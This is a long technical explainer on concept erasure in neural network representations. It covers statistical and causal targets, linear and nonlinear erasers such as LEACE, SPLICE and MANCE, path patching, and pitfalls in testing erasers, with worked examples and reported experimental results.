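Linear erasure has a similar limitation. Suppose female nurses write more formally than male nurses, while female engineers write less formally than male engineers by the same amount. If gender and profession are unrelated and the professions are equally common, the differences cancel and formality has zero covariance with gender. A linear eraser with the global target would leave formality in place, even though it is a clue to gender within each profession.

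This problem can also occur in real data. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports tests that used a separate linear probe for each value of the task label. Low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within each value. On Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, most methods satisfied the global linear limit but left high conditional leakage.

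### One condition with three causal meanings

The equation from He and colleagues doesn't specify causal directions, so the causal meaning of its two parts depends on why W and Z are associated. In each graph below, W and Z also influence E directly.

| Graph | Example | Part that runs through W | What the conditional target removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → W | Gender influences profession | Z's influence through W | Z's influence by other routes |
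| W → Z | A collapsed lung leads to a chest tube | Correlation because W influences both Z and E | All of Z's influence |
| W ← U → Z | The preceding text influences both a verb and its number | Correlation because U influences both W and Z | All of Z's influence, if U affects E only through W and Z |

As with the two lending scenarios, all three graphs can produce the same data and therefore the same eraser.

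When Z influences W, the conditional target separates the direct path from the mediated one. Tian, He and colleagues (2024) use this in *SPARC* to remove the direct influence of attributes such as sex from medical predictions. Some diseases are more common in one sex, so they want to keep influence that runs through the diagnosis. They prove that if the input contains no information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis provides, the attribute has no direct effect on the prediction. This is useful for X-rays, where estimating the probabilities of counterfactual images is impractical. Their method instead trains one network to predict the attribute from the image and the diagnosis, and another to alter the image so that the first network fails.

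In the hospital example, the causal arrow runs the other way, from the collapsed lung to the tube. If doctors inserted chest tubes by coin toss, tubes would still show up on X-rays but would no longer predict collapsed lungs. The part that runs through W would vanish, so it isn't an influence of the tube. The global target removes it anyway, along with information about the lung, which damages the diagnosis without helping someone who only wants to remove the tube's influence. With the percentages used above, patients with a tube would have to score 0.6 lower for a collapsed lung than patients in the same condition without one.

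### Paths that one label cannot separate

The conditional target matches the path target only if every route through W is acceptable and no other route is. In the earlier example of a nursing post, experience is a resolving variable and the wording of the CV is a proxy, so whether the targets match depends on whether the remaining routes are treated as acceptable by default.

Under the sceptical default, the correction subtracts 3 from every woman's wording value. Women and men with the same experience then have the same distribution of wording, so the conditional target holds when W is experience.

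Under the benevolent default, the correction subtracts 4, because the effect of experience through wording must also be removed. Women and men now have the same average wording, but at equal experience women's wording is 1 lower than men's. Women still have 2 more units of experience on average. The edited features therefore fail both the global and the conditional target, although they are exactly what the employer asked for. In such a case, an engineer has to compute the path-specific effect.

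### Hidden causes of the permitted label

Holding W fixed can also create an association that has nothing to do with Z's influence. Suppose half the people in a town are women, half are determined, and the two traits are unrelated. All the women become nurses, but only the determined men do. Among the nurses, every man is then determined, but only half the women are.

Among nurses, a lack of determination now makes it more likely that the person is a woman, although gender does not influence determination. Nursing is a collider, a variable that two others both influence, and selecting people by a collider can make its causes correlated. If the representation records determination as 1 or 0, the within-label part of its covariance with gender is −1/12 and the part due to W is +1/12. The two parts cancel, so the global target does not require the eraser to remove determination, but the conditional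 target does because the within-label part is not zero.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. Determination is a real clue to a nurse's gender, so anyone trying to hide gender should remove it. But removing determination makes no sense if the aim is to block gender's direct influence. Kruskal made the same kind of objection to the Berkeley analysis, with state of residence in place of determination. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* describes the same problem in research on how a mother's education affects her child's. If researchers compare only families where the fathers are equally educated, unmeasured traits of the father become correlated with the mother's education.

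If someone has measured determination, the engineer can remove the false association by holding both determination and profession fixed. Otherwise, the conditional target has no reliable causal interpretation in this graph.

### Which independence a causal structure implies

Some engineers have a different goal: a prediction should not change at all if Z changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call this counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Nobody observes the same text with two values of Z, so they worked out which independence condition an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. W is now the label the model predicts, and it is correlated with Z through a common cause or through how people selected the data.

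1. *The label influences the text.* A reviewer's star rating (W) shapes a film review, as does the film's genre (Z). An invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that genre does not influence. Those parts are related to genre only through the rating, so the predictor must satisfy the conditional target.
2. *The text influences the label, and W and Z share a cause.* Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful (W), and Z is how positive the review is. Perhaps books attract both kinder reviews and more generous voters. The parts of the text that positivity does not influence are unrelated to it, so the predictor must satisfy the global target. Helpfulness is a collider here, so holding it fixed would create a false association.
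3. *The text influences the label, and selection links W and Z.* If whether a review enters the dataset depends on W and Z, the selection makes the relevant text correlated with Z through W. Holding W fixed removes that correlation, so the predictor must satisfy the conditional target. This case also requires that the text Z does not influence contain all the information about W once Z is known.

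Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add the case in which the text or image determines the label and the label influences Z, which requires the conditional target. They prove that no single fixed condition works for every structure. They tested image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label and whose rotation varied separately. When colour and rotation changed at once, existing methods scored below 50%, worse than guessing. A method that chose its conditions from the causal graph scored 54.1%, only slightly better than guessing.

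Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, match three common faults in data to three fairness criteria. They simulated each fault in a census dataset and measured the gaps between groups for a counterfactually fair predictor:

| Fault in the data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
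| The recorded label is wrong more often for one group | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection depends on the label and the group | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection depends on the predictors and the group | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Calibration means that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. In each row, the gap closest to zero is the one their theory predicts. In the first row's example, race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. An eraser that used recorded crime as the permitted label W would therefore preserve the bias in the records.

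### What independence cannot guarantee

Meeting the right condition does not prove that Z has no influence. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) consider a binary outcome that is 0 for 80% of women and 80% of men. Gender might affect nobody's outcome, but the data would be identical if 20% of people would get a 1 only as women and another 20% only as men, in which case a change of gender would alter the outcome for 40% of people. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independence conditions limits how many people a change in Z would affect.

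The conditional target has the same weakness. Bhadane and colleagues build an admissions model in which changing an applicant's sex, while keeping the department fixed, reverses every decision. Half the women and half the men in each department get in, so the decisions look independent of sex.

Anthis and Veitch avoid this problem by assuming faithfulness, but erased representations violate that assumption. If the graph is right, an erased representation that fails an independence test is probably not invariant, but passing the test does not establish invariance.

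### Choosing a target

The choice of statistical target depends first on the purpose of the erasure. If the purpose is privacy, the target does not depend on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph, but if it is to remove an influence, the graph determines which condition is appropriate.

| Purpose | Graph or data | Target | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide Z from someone who sees only E′ | Any | Global | Loses information about W if W and Z are associated; Z may reappear once W is known |
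| Share E′ for a task without revealing more about Z than W does | Any | Conditional | W itself may reveal a great deal about Z |
| Keep Z's influence through W and remove the rest | Z → W, with no hidden common cause of W and E | Conditional | Removes harmless effects of Z that W does not cover |
| Keep Z's influence through W and remove the rest | Z → W, with a hidden common cause of W and E | Path, after measuring or modelling the hidden cause | The answer depends on the model of the hidden cause |
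| Keep only some of the paths through W | Z → W, with acceptable and unacceptable paths after W | Path | Data may not determine the effect |
| Remove all of Z's influence but keep W | W → Z, or a common cause that affects E only through W and Z | Conditional | The global target would destroy information that Z did not influence |
| Predict W without any influence from Z | The input influences W, and W and Z share a cause | Global | Holding W fixed creates a false association |
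| Predict W without any influence from Z | The input influences W, and selection depends on W and Z | Conditional | Fails if W and Z also share a hidden cause |
| Predict an outcome whose records are biased by group | Z affects the recorded label but not the true outcome | Global | Conditioning on the record preserves its bias |

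## Choosing an edit that keeps the permitted information

A statistical target specifies what information should not be recoverable from the erased vectors, but many edits can meet it. The usual way to achieve linear guardedness for gender is to move each vector along the direction between the average vectors for women and men. Erasers that do this still differ in where along that direction they leave each vector, and this choice may strongly affect a model that uses the edited vectors.

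### LEACE

LEACE, the eraser from Belrose and colleagues, makes the smallest change that achieves linear guardedness. Let m be the average vector and let c be Cov(E, Z), which points along the line between the two averages. Let A be the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. The formula is

E′ = E − A⁻¹ΠA(E − m),

where Π projects onto the direction Ac. In words:

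1. Subtract the average vector and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the part that lies along the whitened concept direction.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract this part from the original vector.

For a yes-or-no concept Z, let Ẑ be the least-squares linear prediction of Z from the vector. LEACE is then equivalent to regressing each entry of the vector on Ẑ and keeping the residuals.

This recipe helps show why the change is the smallest possible. Suppose an eraser subtracts a linear function L of the vector from one entry. To bring that entry's covariance with Z to zero, L must have the same covariance with Z as the entry has. L can be split into a multiple of Ẑ and a remainder uncorrelated with Ẑ. The remainder makes the change larger without removing any more of the concept, so the smallest L is a multiple of Ẑ. The same argument applies to every entry and every weighted combination of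 entries. LEACE therefore minimises the average squared change under every distance that comes from an inner product, and the engineer doesn't have to choose between them.

Earlier methods used orthogonal projection, which moves each vector to the nearest point in the plane at right angles to c. Linear guardedness doesn't require that particular plane, and LEACE usually finds one with a smaller average squared change. In the earlier drawing with a profession axis and a gender axis, that change is 1.53 under orthogonal projection and 1.36 under LEACE.

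### Protecting a permitted label

LEACE uses no information about what the vectors are for, so it can bring female nurses and male engineers closer together on the profession axis, as it does in the drawing. SPLICE (also written SPLINCE), from Holstege and colleagues, adds a constraint to prevent this kind of loss. Let b be Cov(E, W), the covariance between the vectors and the permitted label. The eraser multiplies the centred vectors by a matrix P that satisfies

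Pc = 0 and Pb = b.

The condition on c removes the concept, and the condition on b leaves the covariance with profession exactly as it was. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the vectors least:

P = A⁻¹V(NᵀV)⁻¹NᵀA.

The columns of N span the whitened directions orthogonal to Ac. The columns of V span Ab and every direction orthogonal to both Ab and Ac. No solution exists if Ab and Ac point in the same direction, because P would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

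In the drawing, SPLICE takes the profession coordinate that LEACE leaves, which is profession minus 0.6 times gender, and multiplies it by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the profession and gender axes. The factor is about 1.6 for the correlation of 0.6 used here, and would be 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. This scaling restores the covariance with profession but cannot restore information about individuals. Male nurses move from 1 to 2.5 on the profession axis, while female nurses move from 1 to 0.63.

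Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to photographs of faces, where the stretching is visible. They used it to erase smiling while preserving glasses, in pictures where the two usually went together. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and lighten it for people who didn't.

TC-LEACE aims the same machinery at the conditional target. It uses c₀ and c₁, the covariances between the vectors and Z within each value of W, instead of the overall covariance c. Putting both into LEACE's formula gives

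E′ = E − A⁻¹ΠA(E − m),

where Π now projects onto the span of Ac₀ and Ac₁. A single matrix then brings both within-label covariances to zero. The engineer needs each example's profession to fit the eraser, but not to use it on a new CV.

Within each profession in the drawing, women and men differ only on the gender axis, so the formula leaves the profession axis alone. It replaces the gender coordinate with 0.6 times profession, which is the best guess of gender from profession. The table gives each applicant's profession and gender coordinates under the different erasers:

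| Applicant | Before | LEACE | SPLICE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.63, 0.38) | (1, 0.6) |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.6) |
| Female engineer | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−2.5, −1.5) | (−1, −0.6) |
| Male engineer | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.63, −0.38) | (−1, −0.6) |
| Average squared change | 0 | 1.36 | 2.13 | 0.64 |

TC-LEACE changes the vectors least because it is designed to remove only the gap between women and men in the same profession. Anyone can still guess gender from profession, which the employer has accepted. LEACE and SPLICE prevent linear prediction of gender, but both leave a gap within professions, and SPLICE makes it larger. Any eraser that prevents this prediction and keeps a linear signal for profession must leave such a gap.

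TC-LEACE also has drawbacks that a two-dimensional drawing doesn't show. With 28 professions, the eraser may have to remove up to 28 directions for a single yes-or-no concept, and it has to estimate some of them from professions with few examples. If one of these directions also separates the professions, removing it removes some of the permitted information. Adding SPLICE's constraint could prevent this, provided the directions to preserve do not overlap with those to remove.

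### When retraining makes erasers equivalent

LEACE and SPLICE map the applicants' vectors to different points, but both keep the same single number for each applicant. A new linear layer trained on LEACE's vectors can make up for the missing stretch with larger weights.

Holstege and colleagues proved a general version of this. When two projections remove the same directions, linear layers trained on their outputs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions for every input, provided the best fit is unique. This is because an invertible linear map turns one projection's output into the other's, so neither output contains linear information that the other lacks. The theorem doesn't make TC-LEACE equivalent to LEACE, because they remove different directions.

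The choice between LEACE and SPLICE therefore matters in two situations. The first is when a new layer is trained with regularisation, which penalises the large weights the layer needs to use a signal that the eraser has shrunk. The second is when the existing layer is kept without retraining, because its weights were fitted to the signal at its original size.

To test the regularised case, Holstege and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and predicted whether each person was a professor. They varied how often professors in the training data were men, then tested on data with no link between gender and profession. When the professor and male labels matched 90% of the time, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance with profession and orthogonal projection kept 0.1%, while SPLICE kept all of it by design. SPLICE's predictions were also more accurate, but this advantage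 disappeared as the researchers weakened the regularisation. On the full dataset of 28 professions, the accuracy of LEACE and SPLICE differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, with or without retraining. SPLICE's extra constraint seems worthwhile only when the concept and the permitted label are strongly associated.

### Stereotypes and facts in Llama models

SPLICE should help most with large language models, because people don't usually retrain the last layer after erasure. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had two scores. The stereotype score measured how strongly people associate the job with men, and is high for "plumber". The factual score measured whether the word itself refers to a man, and is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress".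 They erased the stereotype score and used SPLICE to preserve the factual one.

The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means the score has no influence.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
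| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both erasers removed the influence of stereotypes and slightly overshot. Holstege and colleagues conclude that SPLICE preserved or increased the model's reliance on factual information, and present this as a success.

If the aim is a model that treats "waitress" as it did before, though, both a rise and a fall in the factual figure are errors, and their sizes can be compared as ratios. For Llama 2 7B, LEACE divided the figure by 1.3 and SPLICE multiplied it by 1.5. LEACE was also closer to the original for Llama 2 13B, and SPLICE was closer only for Llama 3 8B. The stereotype and factual scores were uncorrelated in the test prompts, so the rise can't just be the old stereotype effect. It looks like the stretching in the drawing. Editing the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B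 instead of one raised the factual figure under SPLICE to 78.17, five times the original.

This result may suit someone who wants a model to pay more attention to the word "waitress". But SPLICE only preserves a covariance at the layer where it operates, and its constraints don't control how strongly later computations respond. An engineer who promised to leave permitted information alone should therefore compare each prediction with the one the model made before the edit.

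A second task was to identify which of two professions a pronoun referred to. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other erasers for two of three Llama models. Its performance on Llama 2 7B fell as the researchers applied it to more layers, possibly because it had to preserve covariances with 40 professions at once.

### How much can survive nonlinear erasure

The erasers so far stop only linear predictors. To stop every predictor, E′ must be independent of Z, and that limits how much information can survive. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, state the limit for vectors that determine the concept:

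I(E′; E) ≤ H(E | Z).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the erased vector contains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original vector, in bits, that remains once Z is known. The bound holds because the information E′ contains about E is the sum of its information about Z, which is zero, and its information about the rest of E given Z, which cannot exceed H(E | Z).

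An eraser can reach the limit only under special conditions. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible vectors and that no vector occurs in both groups. If the two groups' vectors also have the same list of probabilities, in any order, the eraser pairs each woman's vector with a man's vector of equal probability and gives both the same output. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible with some randomness in the output, but it loses more information.

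The CV example meets these conditions, where 80% of women are nurses and 80% of men are engineers. The eraser therefore gives female nurses and male engineers one output, and female engineers and male nurses another, so the output records whether an applicant's profession is usual for their gender. This reaches the limit of 0.72 bits, but half the applicants with each output are nurses, so the erased vector contains no information about profession.

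A less efficient eraser would serve the employer better. Any prediction that is independent of gender must label the same share of women and men as nurses, so in this pool it can be at most 70% accurate. An eraser that keeps fewer bits can reach 70%, while with the one that keeps the most bits, the employer can only guess, with 50% accuracy. The limit applies to the total amount of information that survives, whether or not that information is permitted.

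### What nonlinear erasers assume

Choosing which vectors to pair means deciding who Anna would have been as a man. The data don't contain that answer, so every practical method relies on an assumption about which information to keep.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* assumes that each vector E depends only on the concept Z and one hidden factor that is independent of Z and contains everything worth keeping. The method trains an encoder to turn E into E′ and a decoder to reconstruct E from E′ and Z, with a penalty on dependence between E′ and Z. Since the decoder receives Z separately, E′ only has to supply the remaining information. If the reconstruction is perfect and E′ is independent of Z, then E′ contains all the information in the hidden factor and reaches the limit of Chowdhury and colleagues.

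This method lowered gender prediction to roughly chance on BERT's vectors for biographies, while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The improvement is substantial, but the independence assumption is strong. In the CV example, the only factor that satisfies the assumption is whether the applicant's profession is usual for their gender. A decoder that followed the assumption exactly would turn a female nurse into a male engineer. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is idealised, although the loss in the simulation described earlier was gradual.

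Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, makes a more specific assumption, that changing the concept mostly shifts a vector by a fixed amount. The method works as follows:

1. A classifier predicts the concept from the vector.
2. The eraser rotates all the vectors, then reshapes each coordinate so that its values follow a standard bell curve within each predicted group.
3. It repeats the rotation and reshaping until the groups' distributions match.

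The initial reshaping is roughly a shift that aligns the groups' medians. Every operation is reversible within a group, so running the steps forwards for a woman and then backwards for a man produces a counterfactual vector. The method needs a nearly perfect classifier, because it moves a misclassified vector in roughly the wrong direction.

With MUtE, profession accuracy on the biographies fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. With two older nonlinear erasers, it fell to 55.4% and 51.2%. Saillenfest converted some of the counterfactual vectors back into text and found that 85% of the gendered words matched the new gender, against 46% for a simple shift. But the text overlapped much less with the correctly rewritten biographies than the simple shift's did. In one example, changing a man to a woman also changed the source of the person's doctorate from the University of South Carolina to "Eric University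 in Pennsylvania", a detail an employer would want the edit to preserve. Some of this damage comes from converting vectors to text, since even correct counterfactual vectors did not give perfect sentences.

Obliviator, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measures dependence with a quantity called HSIC, which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of two variables. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. In each round, an encoder is trained to reduce the HSIC between the new vectors and the concept while keeping it high between the new vectors and the original ones. If task labels are available, the encoder is also trained to keep the HSIC between the new vectors and the labels high. A second step selects features that are informative about the original vectors and any task labels but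 uncorrelated with the concept.

Obliviator is built on the implicit assumption that the information worth keeping has a strong measured dependence on the original vectors or the task labels. Information with a weaker dependence may be lost, which is probably why task labels helped so much in the experiments. The trade-off between erasure and accuracy also worsened when the researchers fitted Obliviator on a skewed sample. But when they used vectors from the language model DeepSeek and profession labels, fully erasing gender reduced accuracy only mildly. The researchers suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between the concept and the task. That can only be part of the explanation, because the 70% ceiling in the CV example applies to any model whose predictions are independent of gender.

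Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, make an assumption about geometry. Vectors that a model computes from ordinary inputs occupy a small part of the available space, and the researchers picture that part as a curved surface. They assume that edits along this surface preserve other concepts better than edits that leave it. Their eraser repeats these steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
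2. Find the unedited vectors nearest to the one being edited, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these local directions.
4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences in how the two groups' vectors spread out. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased gender, sycophancy and safety, and checked for damage to profession, the preferred answer and helpfulness, respectively. When profession accuracy could fall by at most 5 percentage points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator in none. MANCE++ reduced safety prediction to chance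 in 11 models with at most 1 point of damage to helpfulness. Linear erasers already removed sycophancy, so using the surface made no difference there.

A version without the surface constraint left the probe 6–10 points above chance on average, even though this average excluded cases where the edit did too much damage. This is good evidence that the constraint helps. However, Avitan and colleagues chose the stopping point for each iterative eraser using the same test data they reported results on, which makes these erasers look somewhat better than they are. They also acknowledge that they measured damage only to the chosen control concepts. The surface reflects correlations in the data, so natural variation near the representation of a female nurse may well include directions along which gender and profession change together, and the constraint permits edits along them.

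All four methods are designed for the global target. SPARC, Tian and colleagues' method, comes closer to being a nonlinear eraser for the conditional target.

### Edits to one route through a network

Every eraser so far treats the vector as if it had one use, but in a language model many components read the same vector. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons that process each word separately. Both read the vector and add their results to it for later layers to use. A model that summarises Anna's CV needs her gender to write "she", but should not use it to decide whether to recommend an interview. If an eraser removes gender from the vector at layer 10, every later component loses it.

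To find out which components use gender for which purpose, researchers apply the definitions of direct and indirect effects to the network itself. In causal mediation analysis, a component of the network is the mediator:

1. Run the model on a CV that names the applicant as Anna, and record the output of every component.
2. Run it on the same CV with the name Adam, and record the outputs again.
3. Run it on Anna's CV once more, but replace one component's output with the output recorded for Adam.

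The change in the interview score is the natural indirect effect through that component. Path patching gives Adam's version of the output to only one of the later components that read it, while the others still receive Anna's. The change in the score is then a path-specific effect.

Suppose a head at layer 10 writes the applicant's gender into the vector. Replacing the head's input to a component that assesses qualifications changes the interview score by 3 points, and replacing its input to a component that determines pronouns changes the score by 1 point. If an engineer edits only the route to the qualifications component, gender still influences the score by 1 point, because the pronoun component's output also affects the score.

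This kind of edit is simple if the eraser is linear. A component first multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, so the engineer can apply the eraser to that component's input just before the multiplication, while the other components still receive the original vector. This has the same effect as permanently changing that component's weights.

The number of routes makes this difficult. Information can pass through each block or skip it, so a stack of 32 blocks has 2³², or about four billion, routes from start to finish, and the same information may travel along several of them. If the two uses belong to separate programs, the employer can instead give the screening program erased vectors and the letter-writing program the original ones, which is easier.

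Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter*, tried to block harmful content along its routes through a network. They located the layer where harmful meaning emerges and the neurons there that respond to it. They set those neurons to zero and measured how much each later neuron changed, weighting the change by how often and how strongly that later neuron normally fires. Then they scaled down the later neurons with the highest scores. Across five kinds of attack, Llama 3 8B resisted 99.6% of attacks, up from 63.2%, and Mistral 7B resisted 98.8%, up from 6.6%.

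Shi and colleagues use paths to choose which neurons to suppress, then multiply each chosen neuron's output by the same factor for every later component. A neuron that helps with both a dangerous request and a chemistry lesson is therefore weakened in both, although they describe the edit as severing a path. Setting neurons to zero is also a cruder test than replacing their outputs with those from a matched prompt, since zero may be a value they rarely take.

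### The network's graph and the world's graph

The graph inside a network has some advantages over the graphs in earlier sections. Engineers know every arrow, because they have the program, and no hidden variable influences two components. Engineers can also solve the recanting witness problem, because they can run the network on both versions of a CV and send either version of a component's output along any arrow.

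But the network's graph starts with the text. If gender influenced Anna's choice of nursing, it did so before anyone typed her CV, and the word "nurse" is the same in both versions of the prompt. Path patching with swapped names therefore measures only the name's effect. This suits someone who has labelled profession as a resolving variable and the name as a proxy. Someone who considers the influence through profession unacceptable has to vary the profession in the prompts too, and needs the graph of the world to decide how.

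The labels also don't transfer automatically to the network. "Profession" is a single variable in the graph of the world, but the network may have dozens of components that each respond to a mixture of profession, gender and tone. Blocking a component amounts to blocking a proxy only if the component handles little else. Patched components may also receive combinations that no real prompt would produce, such as Adam's name from one source and Anna's pronouns from another, and their responses may then reveal little about ordinary use.

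### Matching the eraser to the job

The choice of edit depends on which labels are available, who or what will read the edited vectors, and whether the model that receives them stays frozen. If the vectors go back into a frozen model, they must keep their original length. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator doesn't guarantee this. The encoder and decoder method produces vectors of the right length only when the decoder receives a value for the concept, so inside a model it can change one value to another but cannot leave the concept without a value.

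A linear eraser may need to act on several layers, because later layers can recompute the concept from other information. In that case, the engineer should fit the eraser one layer at a time, using the vectors that result from the earlier edits.

| Reader of the edited vectors | Labels needed | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new linear layer without regularisation | Z | LEACE, or any eraser that removes the same directions | Permitted information in those directions is gone |
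| A frozen model | Z | LEACE | Nonlinear components may still recover Z |
| A frozen model or a regularised linear layer, with Z and W strongly associated | Z and W | SPLICE | It may exaggerate W |
| A linear reader that is allowed to know W | Z and W for the same examples | TC-LEACE | It may remove many directions if W has many values |
| A new nonlinear classifier for an unknown task | Z | Encoder and decoder, or MUtE | The assumption about hidden information may be wrong |
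| A new nonlinear classifier for a known task | Z and W | Obliviator with task labels, compared with the encoder and decoder | Information unrelated to W may disappear |
| A frozen model whose nonlinear components must not use Z | Z and several control concepts | MANCE++ | Concepts that nobody measured may suffer |
| One component of a frozen model | Z and matched prompts | A linear eraser in front of that component | Z may arrive by another route |

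## Testing what was removed and what was lost

An eraser can leave some of the concept behind (under-removal), damage information that should have stayed (over-removal), or do both. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) shows these failures in image generators after the removal of an object such as a horse. After removal with a method called SEOT, 24.5% of prompts that only hinted at the object, such as "a jockey at the racetrack", still produced it, compared with 3.5% for another method, STEREO. But STEREO scored 18 on a measure of how well related objects such as donkeys survived, while SEOT scored 85. None of thirteen methods did well on both measures. STEREO did the most damage where the removed object's activations overlapped most with those of related objects. Its score was 32 when castles were removed (27% overlap) and 2 when dogs were removed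 (89% overlap).

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* follows the usual protocol for testing an eraser, which is to train two new classifiers on the erased vectors, one to predict the concept and one to predict the task label. Both results can look good even when the erasure is bad.

### Probes at chance

A linear probe trained on the same data as LEACE gives everybody the same score, so its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random woman above a random man, is exactly 0.5. Every such test by He and colleagues gave 0.5, including many where a neural network could easily recover the concept. This score follows from LEACE's formula, so at most it shows that the code works.

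On new data, some linear signal remains because LEACE removes an estimated direction that differs slightly from the true one. He and colleagues estimate the squared length of the leftover difference between the groups, after whitening, as roughly

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where d is the number of entries in the vector, n is the number of fitting examples and p is the share that have the concept. With 768 entries and 10,000 examples, a tenth of which have the concept, someone who knew the leftover direction exactly could reach an AUROC of 0.74. With 100,000 examples, the figure would be 0.58. Real attackers do worse because they have to estimate the direction too.

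A fair test therefore trains a new probe on erased vectors from people whose data was not used to fit the eraser. It should also include a nonlinear probe. When Avitan and colleagues tested LEACE on 39 combinations of language model and concept, a newly trained neural network was on average about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

### Probes that read the wrong feature

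A probe that beats chance may be reading a correlated feature instead of the concept. A small example shows how the proof by Kumar and colleagues, mentioned earlier, works. Suppose there are four applicants, and that the CVs of male nurses and female engineers contain stronger clues to gender than the others:

| Applicant | Profession, gender | After erasing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
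| Male engineer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Female engineer | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the gender coordinate and a probe that gives profession and gender equal weight are both always right. The applicants nearest the first probe's boundary are 1 unit away, while every applicant is 1.41 units from the second's. Training that maximises the distance to the nearest applicants therefore produces the second probe, although using profession doesn't make it more accurate.

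Erasing that probe's direction makes a fair screener unfair. A screener that uses only the profession coordinate gave both nurses a score of 1 before the erasure, but afterward it gives the woman 0 and the man 2.

Kumar and colleagues turned this into a sanity check. They trained a classifier on examples with the same value of the concept, so that it had no reason to use the concept, and then applied an eraser. A good eraser should leave the predictions of such a "clean" classifier unchanged. INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it uses, failed this check because, as mentioned earlier, it reduced a clean text classifier to guessing. That classifier was trained to decide whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never".

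Stopping the erasure earlier did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial dataset where the task label and concept matched 80% of the time. At the point where accuracy first dropped, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. Amnesic probing would also give the wrong result here, because a researcher who saw accuracy drop would conclude that the clean classifier had relied on the concept.

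They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the model and a probe against each other. The probe's accuracy fell only to the level of the correlation between concept and task. A perfect erasure would give the same accuracy, because the task features alone predict the concept that well, but an erasure that leaves some of the concept in place can also give it.

The proofs assume a fixed representation in which task and concept have separate coordinates, and the experiments cover only these two families of erasers. Later researchers have mostly accepted the problem and tried to avoid it. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the concept and task directions together so that the concept directions don't include information about the task.

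Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that removing a concept causes worse problems than replacing its value. They had BERT choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The edits were meant to remove or switch the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the nearby noun ("keys"). To judge the edits, they trained separate probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 1, INLP, the removal method, scored 0.33 for completeness (how far the edit achieved its aim) and 0.78 for selectivity (how little the other property changed). A method that used INLP's own classifiers to switch between singular and plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

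That comparison is somewhat unfair to removal. To count as complete, removal had to leave the probe evenly split between singular and plural, but the probe was never trained on a vector without number, because every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural. Canby and colleagues themselves suggest this as a reason for the low scores.

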